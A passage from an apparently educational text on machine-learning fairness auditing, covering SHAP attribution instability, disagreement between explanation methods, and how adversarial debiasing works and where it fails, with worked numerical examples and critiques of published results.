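The choice of model type, such as boosted trees or logistic regression, can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings between models that made the same predictions. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. Rankings mostly matched between models of the same type but often differed between tree models and linear models. In one case, both types rated a defendant high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the linear one.

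Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions, such as experience counting for more among educated applicants. Trees can represent these interactions but a linear model can't, so more data would not remove the difference. However, the models matched only in their yes-or-no predictions. Interventional SHAP depends only on a model's outputs and the background data, so two models with identical scores for every possible input would get identical attributions. The disagreements show that models can reach the same decisions through different scores, which is a real difference between the models rather than an error in SHAP.

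### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models with different seeds, calculating each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averaging the results. In simulated data, this reduced reversals among correlated features from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data for a single model made no difference, because the variation comes from training.

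Twenty-five models are sometimes too few. For a 5 percent chance of getting a pair in the wrong order, the number required is

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the two tumour measures, Δ is about 0.15σ, so M is about 120. With 25 models, the averages still reversed their order 29.8 percent of the time. The rate was zero with 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so every average of 50 presumably used the same ones.

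Averages are almost never exactly equal, so the method needs a rule for ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error, σ/√M, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. They say that pairs above this threshold reverse in at most about 2.5 percent of models, but their formula doesn't support that. With 25 models and a result of exactly 1.96, about 35 percent of models would have the opposite order. Passing the test is therefore evidence about the average order, which individual models may often reverse.

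Averaging gives up completeness because it reports ties, and it no longer describes the model in use. Averaging Models 1 and 2 gives each input 0.40, which matches neither model, even though only one of them rejected the applicant. Caraker and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting the single model's values, with a warning, when examining a deployed model. Their method also requires several times as much training and, like adversarial debiasing, needs access to the training process.

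### When methods disagree about the same model

Different explanation methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same fixed model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and nearly all said the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

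Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. As an invented example, suppose that two methods explain the same rejected applicant:

| | Income | Debt ratio | Postcode | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Method 2 | −0.25 | −0.08 | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The first four measures below use the top three features, and the last two use all four.

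| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features on both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5/6 |

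Feature agreement is perfect, but the methods differ on whether postcode helped or harmed the applicant, which may be the main question in a bias audit.

The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, which are based on how fast a model's output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the attributions to settle. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but the test compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three.

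The methods disagreed more on the German Credit data, which have 20 features, and disagreed most on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95 percent of the top regions and gave 92 percent of them the same sign.

Many of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different quantities. In the lender's linear model from the section on SHAP, a below-average income gets a negative attribution, but the gradient is positive because earning more would raise the score, and both signs are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to calculate the same quantity. The results of Krishna and colleagues are consistent with this. In two pairs of closely related gradient methods, the methods agreed within each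 pair but disagreed between pairs.

Users had no reliable way to settle the conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, choosing for each pair of methods the defendant whose two rankings agreed best. Even so, 68 percent of responses said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time when it was an option. The most common reasons for preferring an explanation were the method's theory or publication date (33 percent) and a better match with intuition (32 percent).

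Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's figure of 86 percent with an arbitrary method or none therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### What an auditor can report

An auditor who can retrain the model can report each attribution in the deployed model alongside its range across models trained with other seeds, all computed on the same test people. The range should cover individual models, not just their average. If an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.10 across 25 models, the 95 percent interval for the average is about ±0.04, while individual models vary by about ±0.20.

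An auditor who can't retrain the model can still list strongly correlated inputs with similar attributions and warn that retraining could change their order. For tree models, Caraker and colleagues offer a quick check based on how often the trees split on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it missed 73 percent of the unstable pairs, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a pair is stable.

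Correlated features can also share one entry in the report. SHAP values are additive, so the auditor can sum each person's values within a group, then average the absolute totals across people. For income and debt ratio, that average is 0.77 in both credit models. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling readers to treat the features in such a group as interchangeable. This is reasonable for income and debt ratio but not for income and postcode, because the auditor needs to know whether the lender uses postcode as a proxy. Postcode should keep its own entry, and the auditor can change only postcode in the deployed model's inputs and record how the decisions change.

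*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends several checks before reporting that two methods disagree. Both should explain the same output and the same features, fill in missing features in the same way and use the same baseline, and neither should have a large approximation error. Agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right, because LIME and Kernel SHAP both test models on unrealistic combinations of inputs and so can be wrong together. A developer can also train a model to make explanation methods agree, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes as a remedy. Auditors can avoid choosing whichever explanation matches their expectations by fixing the method and its settings before they see any results.

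## How adversarial debiasing works, and what a defeated adversary shows

Adversarial debiasing trains a model against an adversary, a second model trained to predict each person's group. Researchers have repeatedly found that a newly trained classifier can still identify the group when the adversary does no better than chance, so the adversary's failure does not prove that the model no longer reveals the group.

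In 2014, Goodfellow and co-authors trained networks with opposing goals to generate realistic images. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used an adversary to remove a protected attribute from a model's internal representation of the data. Zhang and colleagues attached the adversary to the model's final output instead.

### One training step

Suppose a model, which Zhang and colleagues call the predictor, estimates whether people earn more than $50,000, and the protected attribute is sex. Each training step has four parts:

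1. The predictor gives a person a score, such as a 0.8 probability of a high income. If the person does have a high income, the predictor's loss, L_P, is −ln 0.8, or 0.22.
2. The adversary receives the score and estimates the person's sex, such as a 0.7 probability of being a man. If the person is a man, the adversary's loss, L_A, is −ln 0.7, or 0.36.
3. The training procedure adjusts the adversary's weights to reduce L_A.
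4. It adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce L_P without reducing L_A.

In practice, the procedure averages both losses over a batch of people. The adversary sees the score instead of the yes-or-no decision because the procedure has to calculate how a small change in the predictor's weights would affect L_A, and such a change usually does not change the decision.

In the fourth part, the procedure moves the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

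g − proj_h g − αh

Here g is the gradient of L_P, the direction in which changing the predictor's weights raises L_P fastest, and h is the same for L_A. Ordinary training would use g alone. The middle term, the projection of g onto h, is the part of g that points along h. Subtracting it removes any movement from ordinary training that would affect the adversary's loss. The last term pushes the weights towards a higher loss for the adversary, with strength α.

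Suppose the predictor has two weights, g is (3, 4), h is (0, 2) and α is 0.5. The projection of g onto h is then (0, 4). The table shows the approximate effect of a step of size 0.01 with and without each term.

| Terms used | Result | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (3, 4) | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| g − αh | (3, 3) | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| g − proj_h g − αh | (3, −1) | −0.05 | +0.02 |

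Without the projection, this step would lower the adversary's loss, because the ordinary training gradient outweighs the term meant to raise that loss. With the projection, the adversary's loss rises, but the predictor improves only a fifth as much as in ordinary training. If α were above about 1.1, the predictor would get worse.

The calculation assumes that each weight update follows the formula exactly. Zhang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so an actual update can still help the adversary.

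Choosing α is difficult. Zhang and colleagues first had trouble with local minima on the Adult data, and their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, their target. They got better results by setting α to the square root of the number of steps so far and shrinking the predictor's step size. They still describe the training as "often touchy", because the wrong settings quickly make it diverge. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a debiasing method that needs no demographic data, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical for its task.

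According to its documentation, AIF360 uses a default weight of 0.1 and follows the original paper's suggestion, the square root of the step count, only if the user sets the weight to "None". After 10,000 steps, the paper's rule would give a weight of 100, a thousand times the default. A disappointing result with the default settings is therefore weak evidence against the published method.

### How the adversary's inputs determine the criterion

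A developer pursuing demographic parity gives the adversary only the predictor's score. For equalized odds, the developer also gives it the true outcome. For equal opportunity, the developer gives it only the score but trains it only on people with the relevant true outcome, such as those who would repay a loan.

The hiring system from the first section shows why the true outcome matters. It selects 50 of 100 applicants from group a and 30 of 100 from group b, with equal error rates. For simplicity, suppose the adversary sees the decision instead of a score. The table gives the probability that an applicant belongs to group a, which is the best estimate an adversary could make.

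| What the adversary knows | If selected | If rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 62.5% | 41.7% |
| Decision, and that the applicant is qualified | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Decision, and that the applicant is unqualified | 35.7% | 35.7% |

An adversary that is given only the decision can use it to better predict the applicant's group, so training for demographic parity would push the system to change. The adversary for equalized odds is also given whether the applicant is qualified, and the decision then does not improve its prediction. The system therefore already defeats this adversary, although its impact ratio is 0.6.

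Users of AIF360 can easily mistake one fairness criterion for another. Defrance and colleagues list its adversarial debiasing as a method for demographic parity, and the software's own description mentions only the predictions as the adversary's input. But in the source code of an older version, the adversary also receives the true outcomes, which is the set-up for equalized odds. A lender who used that version to equalise approval rates would have been training for equalized odds instead.

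### The guarantee and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that defeating the adversary can guarantee fairness, but only if it is the best possible adversary. Their proof compares the adversary's average loss with H(Z), the average loss of someone who knows only each group's share of the population. In the Adult test data, where 67 percent of people are men, H(Z) is 0.636. The best possible adversary has an average loss of H(Z | Ŷ), which is lower than H(Z) whenever the score Ŷ carries any information about the group. If that adversary can't get below H(Z), the score is independent of the group, and demographic parity holds at every cut-off. For equalized odds, the same argument compares H(Z | Ŷ, Y) with H(Z | Y), where Y is the true outcome.

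A second proof shows that training will reach this point if the predictor and adversary both converge and the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most uses of neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions. The adversary also needs enough training data to learn the relationship between score and group.

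*On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) presents a theorem that, after adversarial debiasing, no one can infer the attribute from the model's outputs better than by random guessing. The proof relies on the outputs being independent of group, which is the aim of the training, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model whose outputs still depend on group.

A simple adversary gives a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that defeating a linear adversary rules out only a linear relationship between score and group. In an earlier example, the score took the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and a person's group was the square of the score. A linear adversary would do no better than chance on these data, even though the score determines everyone's group.

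The adversary that Zhang and colleagues used for the Adult data also has a limitation. It bases its guess on

w₁s + w₂sy + w₃s(1 − y) + b

where y is the true outcome and s is a sharpened version of the predictor's score, close to 1 for a clear yes and 0 for a clear no. They wanted the adversary to be able to make a different guess for each combination of decision and true outcome. But when s is 0, every term containing y disappears, so the adversary has to make the same guess for everyone with a clear no, whatever they really earn. This may be one reason why early models drifted away from equalized odds. The older AIF360 code uses the same formula.

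### The Adult results, recalculated from the counts

Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult data with and without debiasing for equalized odds. They reported that debiasing lowered overall accuracy only from 86.0 to 84.5 percent and made the error rates for men and women nearly equal. The table adds figures calculated from their published counts.

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
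|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 5,421 | 5,421 | 10,860 | 10,860 |
| Predicted to have a high income | 445 | 640 | 2,759 | 2,373 |
| Of these, correct | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
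| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

The impact ratio for women rose only from 0.32 to 0.54. Exact equalized odds, with error rates close to the debiased model's, would give a ratio of about 0.56, because 30.0 percent of the men had high incomes and only 10.9 percent of the women did. The low ratio is therefore not a failure of the training, and a developer who needs at least 0.8 has to use a different criterion.

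The false negative rates converged because the model missed 222 more high-earning men than before. It also predicted high incomes for 195 more women, but only two of these additional predictions were correct. Women account for 191 of the net increase of 249 errors, although they make up only a third of the test data.

Debiasing also made predictions of high income less reliable for women than for men. Without debiasing, these predictions were correct about equally often for women and men (73 and 75 percent), but debiasing changed the figures to 51 and 78 percent. If a lender used the debiased predictions to approve loans, and high earners repaid while others defaulted, about half of the approved women would default. A report that gives only accuracy and equalized odds would not show this difference.

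Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the sexes in either error rate, but the test data contained only 590 high-earning women. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in false negative rates runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points, so a gap of several points remains possible. The results also cover only one debiased model, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

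### Debiasing an internal representation

A neural network's encoder turns its inputs into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the rest of the network calculates a prediction from it. In the version that Edwards and Storkey introduced, the adversary tries to identify the protected attribute from the representation. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) applies the same idea to image recognition, using an adversary to remove information about gender from a model's intermediate layers.

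In the usual set-up, the adversary minimises its own loss, and the rest of the network minimises

L_P − λL_A

where λ plays the same role as α. A component called a gradient reversal layer implements this. It passes the representation to the adversary unchanged, but when the training signal returns from the adversary to the encoder, it multiplies that signal by −λ. The encoder therefore learns to make the adversary's task harder. This method has no projection term.

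Debiasing the representation offers broader protection than debiasing a single output, because if the representation is independent of the group, so is every prediction calculated from it alone, including predictions for tasks that another developer adds later. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) explains how this relates to the fairness criteria. A representation with the same distribution in every group guarantees demographic parity. If the distributions match only among people with the same true outcome, the representation guarantees equalized odds.

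Both conditions are stricter than the criteria. Demographic parity at one cut-off requires only equal selection rates, which a model can achieve even when its representations differ greatly between groups. Making whole representations match may therefore remove information that would have improved the predictions.

### Testing with a freshly trained classifier

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure means the information is gone. They trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to identify the author's race, gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, to identify the same attribute from the encoder's representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary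 and used the same training and test data.

The data were balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0 percent after 50 rounds of training, but the new classifier reached 56.0 percent. With 10,000 test tweets, that six-point gap above chance is about 12 times the standard error. In all four combinations shown in the table, the adversary ended within about four points of 50 percent.

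| Task and protected attribute | New classifier's accuracy, ordinary training | New classifier's accuracy, adversarial training | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | −2.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | +0.3 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | −1.9 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | −2.2 |

Adversarial training removed some information. It reduced the amount by which the new classifier's accuracy exceeded 50 percent by about three-fifths for race in the sentiment task, but by only a sixth for gender. The race results may be an extreme case, because the race labels were themselves predicted from writers' locations and word choices, which ties them closely to dialect.

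On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier identified race even more accurately, at 59.7 percent. The encoder had also failed to hide race in the tweets it was trained on. When Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested new classifiers entirely on those tweets, accuracy was still between 58.1 and 64.3 percent, so they ruled out overfitting as the main explanation.

A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Each time the adversary learns to use one clue, the encoder learns to hide it, and the adversary has to learn another. The new classifier trains on a fixed representation, so it has time to learn whatever clues remain. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the new classifiers consistently identified the writer's race for some tweets, and that these tweets contained rarer words than the others. They suggest that rare words appeared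 too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. In the sentiment and race experiment, using five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but using two raised it to 57.4 percent. With ten, the network failed to learn the sentiment task. On a more realistic dataset, where 80 percent of the positive tweets came from one racial group and 80 percent of the negative ones from the other, the new classifier's accuracy was 73.5 percent without an adversary, 60.6 percent with one, 70.8 percent with two and 58.6 percent with five. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that developers should always check the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

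### Later attempts to remove more information

*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) argues that starting several adversaries from different random weights doesn't make them different enough, and proposes a method that makes them more diverse. In its experiments, adversarial methods substantially reduced the information about the protected attribute in the output but reduced it little in the representation, partly because the researchers kept a pretrained encoder fixed during adversarial training. INLP, which removes the directions that linear classifiers use to identify the attribute, worked better on the representation. After either kind of method, the attribute could still be predicted with accuracy well above 50 percent.

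Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, searched for leftover sensitive information on a much larger scale. They fitted 225,000 models and used automated machine learning, which tries many types of classifier, for another 110,000 fits. They conclude that methods whose encoders are deterministic and store numbers at full precision have serious trouble removing sensitive information. Such an encoder usually gives different people at least slightly different representations, so a sufficiently powerful classifier may still tell the groups apart.

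Parikh and colleagues compared removal methods on models that detect edema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. They trained several types of classifier to identify the patient's sex from each model's representation. The table shows some of their results as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover different settings of each method.

| Method | Diagnosing edema | Identifying sex |
|---|---|---|
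| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| LEACE, which blocks linear classifiers | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| LEACE applied to added nonlinear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| Several adversaries with other constraints | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Same output for every patient | 0.500 | 0.502 |

A developer who checked only with linear classifiers could have concluded that the information about sex was gone, even though nonlinear classifiers could still identify sex easily. The methods that came closest to removing this information also made the diagnoses less accurate. The last row illustrates that a useless model defeats every adversary. Each result comes from a single training run, and Parikh and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish general limits for any of these methods.

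### Information that is present and information that is used

A model's decisions need not depend on all the information in its representation. Suppose a representation consists of income and sex, and the final calculation gives sex a weight of zero. A new classifier trained on that representation would identify everyone's sex perfectly, but changing the value for sex would not alter any decision. Elazar and Goldberg's results therefore don't establish their claim that if race can be predicted from a representation, the model's decisions probably depend on race.

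Parikh and colleagues found something similar in another experiment with the X-ray models. Among patients with the same edema label, new classifiers identified sex with an AUROC of 0.98 from an ordinary model's representation but only 0.61 from its final score, so most of the information about sex did not reach the score.

Debiasing can also reduce disparities without removing information about the protected attribute. When Parikh and colleagues used gradient reversal on the edema task, new classifiers still identified sex with an AUROC of 0.95. The gap between men and women in the share of patients flagged was 7 percentage points, compared with 15 for the ordinary model in their main experiment, and the equalized odds gap was 3 points instead of 10. Diagnostic performance was about the same. The comparison is rough because the paper reports these models in separate experiments, but it suggests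 that the adversary mainly changed how the model used information about sex rather than removing it.

Parikh and colleagues argue that some information about group membership is often unavoidable. If a disease is more common in men, a representation that captures only signs of the disease will still reveal something about sex. Removing that information would also remove some of the signs of the disease.

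A defeated adversary also doesn't rule out direct discrimination, because a model can use group membership without its output revealing the group. The model trained for demographic parity did this in the earlier toy example. Parikh and colleagues make the related point that if a disease looks different in two groups, forcing the groups' representations to match can require the model to treat similar patients differently.

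### What counts as defeating the adversary

A defeated adversary shows that one classifier failed to identify one attribute in one set of data. How much this means depends partly on how failure is measured, and accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. In the Adult test data, men are 86 percent of the people for whom the ordinary model predicted a high income and 62 percent of the rest. An adversary given only these predictions would be most accurate if it always predicted "man". It would be right 67 percent of the time, the same as it would be without the predictions. Measured by accuracy, the adversary is therefore defeated even though the model has had no debiasing and has an impact ratio of 0.32.

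The adversary's average loss is a better measure, but a large disparity may change it only slightly. A prediction based only on the shares of men and women would have a loss of 0.636. The best possible adversary given only the decisions would have a loss of 0.613 for the ordinary model and 0.628 for the debiased one. A developer who treated 0.628 as close enough to 0.636 would be accepting an impact ratio of 0.54, which means the debiased model selects women at about half the rate of men.

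The result also applies only to the attribute that the adversary was trained to predict. Suppose a company has equal numbers of applicants who are white men, white women, black men and black women, and selects 40, 60, 60 and 40 percent of them respectively. The selection rate is 50 percent for both sexes and for both races. An adversary trained to predict sex and another trained to predict race would both fail, although black women's chance of selection is two-thirds that of white women or black men. According to AIF360's documentation, its current version considers every combination of protected attributes if a user names several. The older version accepted only one attribute at a time and would have missed this disparity.

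## How reliably adversarial debiasing reduces disparities on its own data

The easiest test of a debiased model uses held-out records from the same dataset as its training data. Even on this test, adversarial debiasing has nearly equalized selection rates between groups in some experiments and left the gap unchanged in others, sometimes on the same dataset.

### Results across 44 datasets

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison. They assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, and paired each dataset with its protected attributes to get 136 combinations. For each combination they trained an ordinary logistic regression and seven fairness methods, including adversarial debiasing, each with five random seeds and splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models.

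Many of the fairness methods' results were within 0.01 of the logistic regression's, so the methods often made almost no difference. No method consistently beat the rest. Adversarial debiasing was one of three that tended to rank well, but its rank varied considerably, and its gains in fairness often came with sharp losses in predictive performance.

Simson and colleagues then tried to predict each method's effect on the equalized odds gap from the dataset's characteristics. Every method's effect depended on how easily the protected attribute could be inferred from the other columns, but this mattered less for adversarial debiasing. Its results depended more on structural features, such as the share of yes-or-no and whole-number columns, so the format of the data may affect how well the training works. The researchers describe their results as illustrative, and a good average ranking does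 little to help a developer predict how a method will perform on one new dataset.

### Two opposite results on the Adult data

Two studies tested adversarial debiasing on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and got different results. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no average improvement in demographic parity. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported almost equal selection rates for men and women.

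| | Liu and colleagues | Eberhard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Neural network | Boosted trees |
| Disparity without debiasing | Gap of 16.5 points | Impact ratio of 0.00 |
| Disparity with debiasing | Gap of 16.3 points | Impact ratio of 1.03 |
| Accuracy without debiasing | 85.6% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy with debiasing | 81.6% | 78.0% |
| Reported uncertainty | ±7.5 points (standard deviation between runs) | ±0.02 (95% confidence interval for the mean) |

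Tuning explains part of the difference. Eberhard and colleagues searched for the debiasing strength that gave a ratio of about 1. They call this criterion equalized odds, but it is demographic parity. Their result shows that parity is attainable and what trade-off it requires, but a developer who fixes the strength in advance might not reach it. If they chose that strength using the same test data on which they reported results, the search partly produced the near-perfect ratio.

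The implementations also differ. Eberhard and colleagues used a logistic regression adversary that saw only the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues describe adversarial debiasing as hiding group membership in a network's internal representation, which is a harder task.

Each team also had a reason to favor the result it reported. Liu and colleagues proposed a rival method and added adversarial debiasing as a comparison, so they had little incentive to tune it well. Eberhard and colleagues proposed a way to imitate adversarial debiasing after training, which is useful only if adversarial debiasing works.

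Liu and colleagues' standard deviation of 7.5 points measures the spread between runs, so some runs probably narrowed the gap considerably while others widened it. Eberhard and colleagues' ±0.02 measures only the uncertainty in the average of many tests. They used 50 seeds with five test sets each, and if they calculated the interval from all 250 results, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.19. If the results are also normally distributed, roughly one test in five would fail the four-fifths rule by disadvantaging either women or men.

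The successful result also starts from a weak model. Before debiasing, it predicted a high income for no women, while the ordinary logistic regression of Zhang and colleagues had an impact ratio of 0.32. About 76 percent of people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 76 percent accurate. Debiasing lowered the accuracy of the boosted trees from 80.4 to 78.0 percent, removing more than half of their advantage over that trivial model.

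### Why training runs end in different places

Because the model and the adversary keep adapting to each other, the two can circle around the solution without settling on it.

In a toy version of adversarial debiasing, let b be the model's bias, positive if it favours men and negative if it favours women, and let w be the weight the adversary puts on the model's score when it predicts that someone is a man. The adversary does well when b × w is large. At each step, it adds 0.1b to w to increase this product, while the model subtracts 0.1w from b to reduce it.

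| Step | Model's bias (b) | Adversary's weight (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 |
| 31 | −1.17 | 0.06 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 |

A developer who stops training at step 16 gets a model with almost no bias. But the adversary's weight is largest at that step, so further training pushes the model to favour women. By step 31 this bias is stronger than the original bias towards men, and by step 63 the model favours men again, more strongly than it did at the start.

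In real training, the model's own prediction task and smaller steps can damp these swings, but the example shows how two runs of the same method can end with very different gaps. Liu and colleagues also suggest that accuracy varied more between runs for this method than for the others because adversarial objectives are hard to optimise. A developer can at least choose the debiasing strength and stopping point on validation data, separate from the test data, and report the spread of results over several seeds.

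### A diabetes study with few older patients

Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, tested the method on records of 768 women. They wanted the model to detect diabetes equally well in three age groups, and measured the largest difference in recall (the true positive rate) between the groups. Over five random seeds, the average gap fell from 32.8 to 30.3 points, but its standard deviation was about 27 points. The gap narrowed with three seeds, widened with one and stayed the same with one.

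On the split that the paper reports in detail, the gap in recall between age groups widened from 10.0 to 21.5 points. Only 13 patients in this test set were over 50, and nine of them had diabetes. The debiased model detected seven of those nine cases, and the ordinary model detected five. Of the 16 cases among women under 30, the debiased model detected nine and the ordinary model ten. With groups this small, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 21 points even if the model's true recall were 63 percent at every age.

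In Yata and colleagues' study, average recall over the five seeds fell slightly for the over-50s after debiasing, from 74.4 to 73.3 percent. It also fell for the under-30s, who already had the lowest recall, and rose only for the middle group. Yata and colleagues conclude that debiasing can improve recall for underrepresented groups, but their evidence for this is two patients in one split.

The study's design makes even these small changes hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the debiasing strength on the test data. They also compared a debiased neural network with an ordinary logistic regression, so some of the difference may come from the type of model. The adversary didn't receive the true outcomes, so training pushed the model toward demographic parity instead of equal recall. The two conflict here because diabetes was much more common among the older women.

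### A favourable result in credit

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, reports a much better outcome from 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Alcarva used surnames and postcodes to infer which applicants belonged to a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group. An ordinary logistic regression had an impact ratio of 0.67 and a neural network 0.58. Boosted trees with adversarial debiasing reached 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. Their AUROC was 0.765, compared with 0.792 for the neural network.

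The debiased model is of a third type, so neither 0.67 nor 0.58 is its starting point. Reweighing, a simpler method that gives some training cases more influence so that group and outcome are no longer related, did equally well on the ratio. It raised the logistic regression's ratio to 0.85 and lowered its AUROC only from 0.734 to 0.723.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For the logistic regression, Alcarva gives a difference in approval rates of 5.7 points and a ratio of 0.67, which imply approval rates of about 12 and 17 percent. But 85 percent of borrowers repaid, so a model with those rates could be right at most about a third of the time, far below the reported accuracy of 78.5 percent. The paper also lists a coefficient for the protected group in the final logistic regression, although it says that the model didn't use group features. These problems concern the ordinary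 model, but they also weaken confidence in the 0.84. In addition, the group labels are inferred, and equal approval rates for inferred groups don't guarantee equal rates for the real ones.

### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A developer can close a gap by helping the disadvantaged group or by harming the other one. Philosophers call the second option levelling down. The hiring system from the first section, which selects 50 applicants from one group and 30 from the other, could reach an impact ratio of 1 by selecting 50 from each or 30 from each.

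Adversarial debiasing can equalise error rates by reducing errors for one group or increasing them for the other. The adversary fails equally in both cases, so training settles on whichever reduces the model's accuracy less. In the 2018 Adult results, for example, the error rates converged mainly because the model missed more high-earning men.

Other fairness methods have the same problem. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adjusted the decision thresholds of models in eight evaluations, one of them on loans from Lending Club. On the loans, boosted trees initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, and the adjustment reduced that ratio to 0.97. But it also raised the predicted default rate for every quarter of borrowers from under 4 percent to about 40 percent, when only 20 percent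 of borrowers actually defaulted. If the lender refused everyone with a predicted default, poor borrowers would be far worse off than before, even though the ratio is close to 1.

Part of that rise comes from the software's switch to maximising balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal importance. Narla didn't measure this effect separately from that of the fairness constraint.

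A gap can also close because a model gives nearly everyone a favorable prediction, as the law-school model in the section on LIME did. In Eberhard and colleagues' test on the German Credit data, adversarial debiasing raised the impact ratio from 0.82 to 1.00, with an accuracy of 69.8 percent. Because 70 percent of applicants in that dataset are good risks, approving every applicant would give an accuracy of 70 percent and a ratio of exactly 1. The debiased model probably approved nearly everyone.

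An auditor can detect all of these cases by comparing each group's selection and error rates before and after debiasing, but not from the gap or ratio alone.

### Attributes the adversary was not given

Simson and colleagues note that most fairness methods target one protected attribute at a time. Debiasing for one attribute can create a disparity in another. Suppose a lender's model favours men because it rewards long, unbroken employment. Adversarial debiasing for sex could lead the model to rely more on recent qualifications, which favour younger applicants. The invented figures below are approvals per 100 applicants.

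| | Before debiasing for sex | After |
|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 40 | 65 |
| Older women | 40 | 35 |
| Younger men | 60 | 55 |
| Older men | 60 | 45 |

The approval rate is now 50 percent for both sexes, so the adversary can't use the decisions to predict an applicant's sex. But approval rates by age, which were equal at 50 percent, are now 60 percent for younger applicants and 40 percent for older ones. Older women have lost approvals, even though the debiasing was meant to help women.

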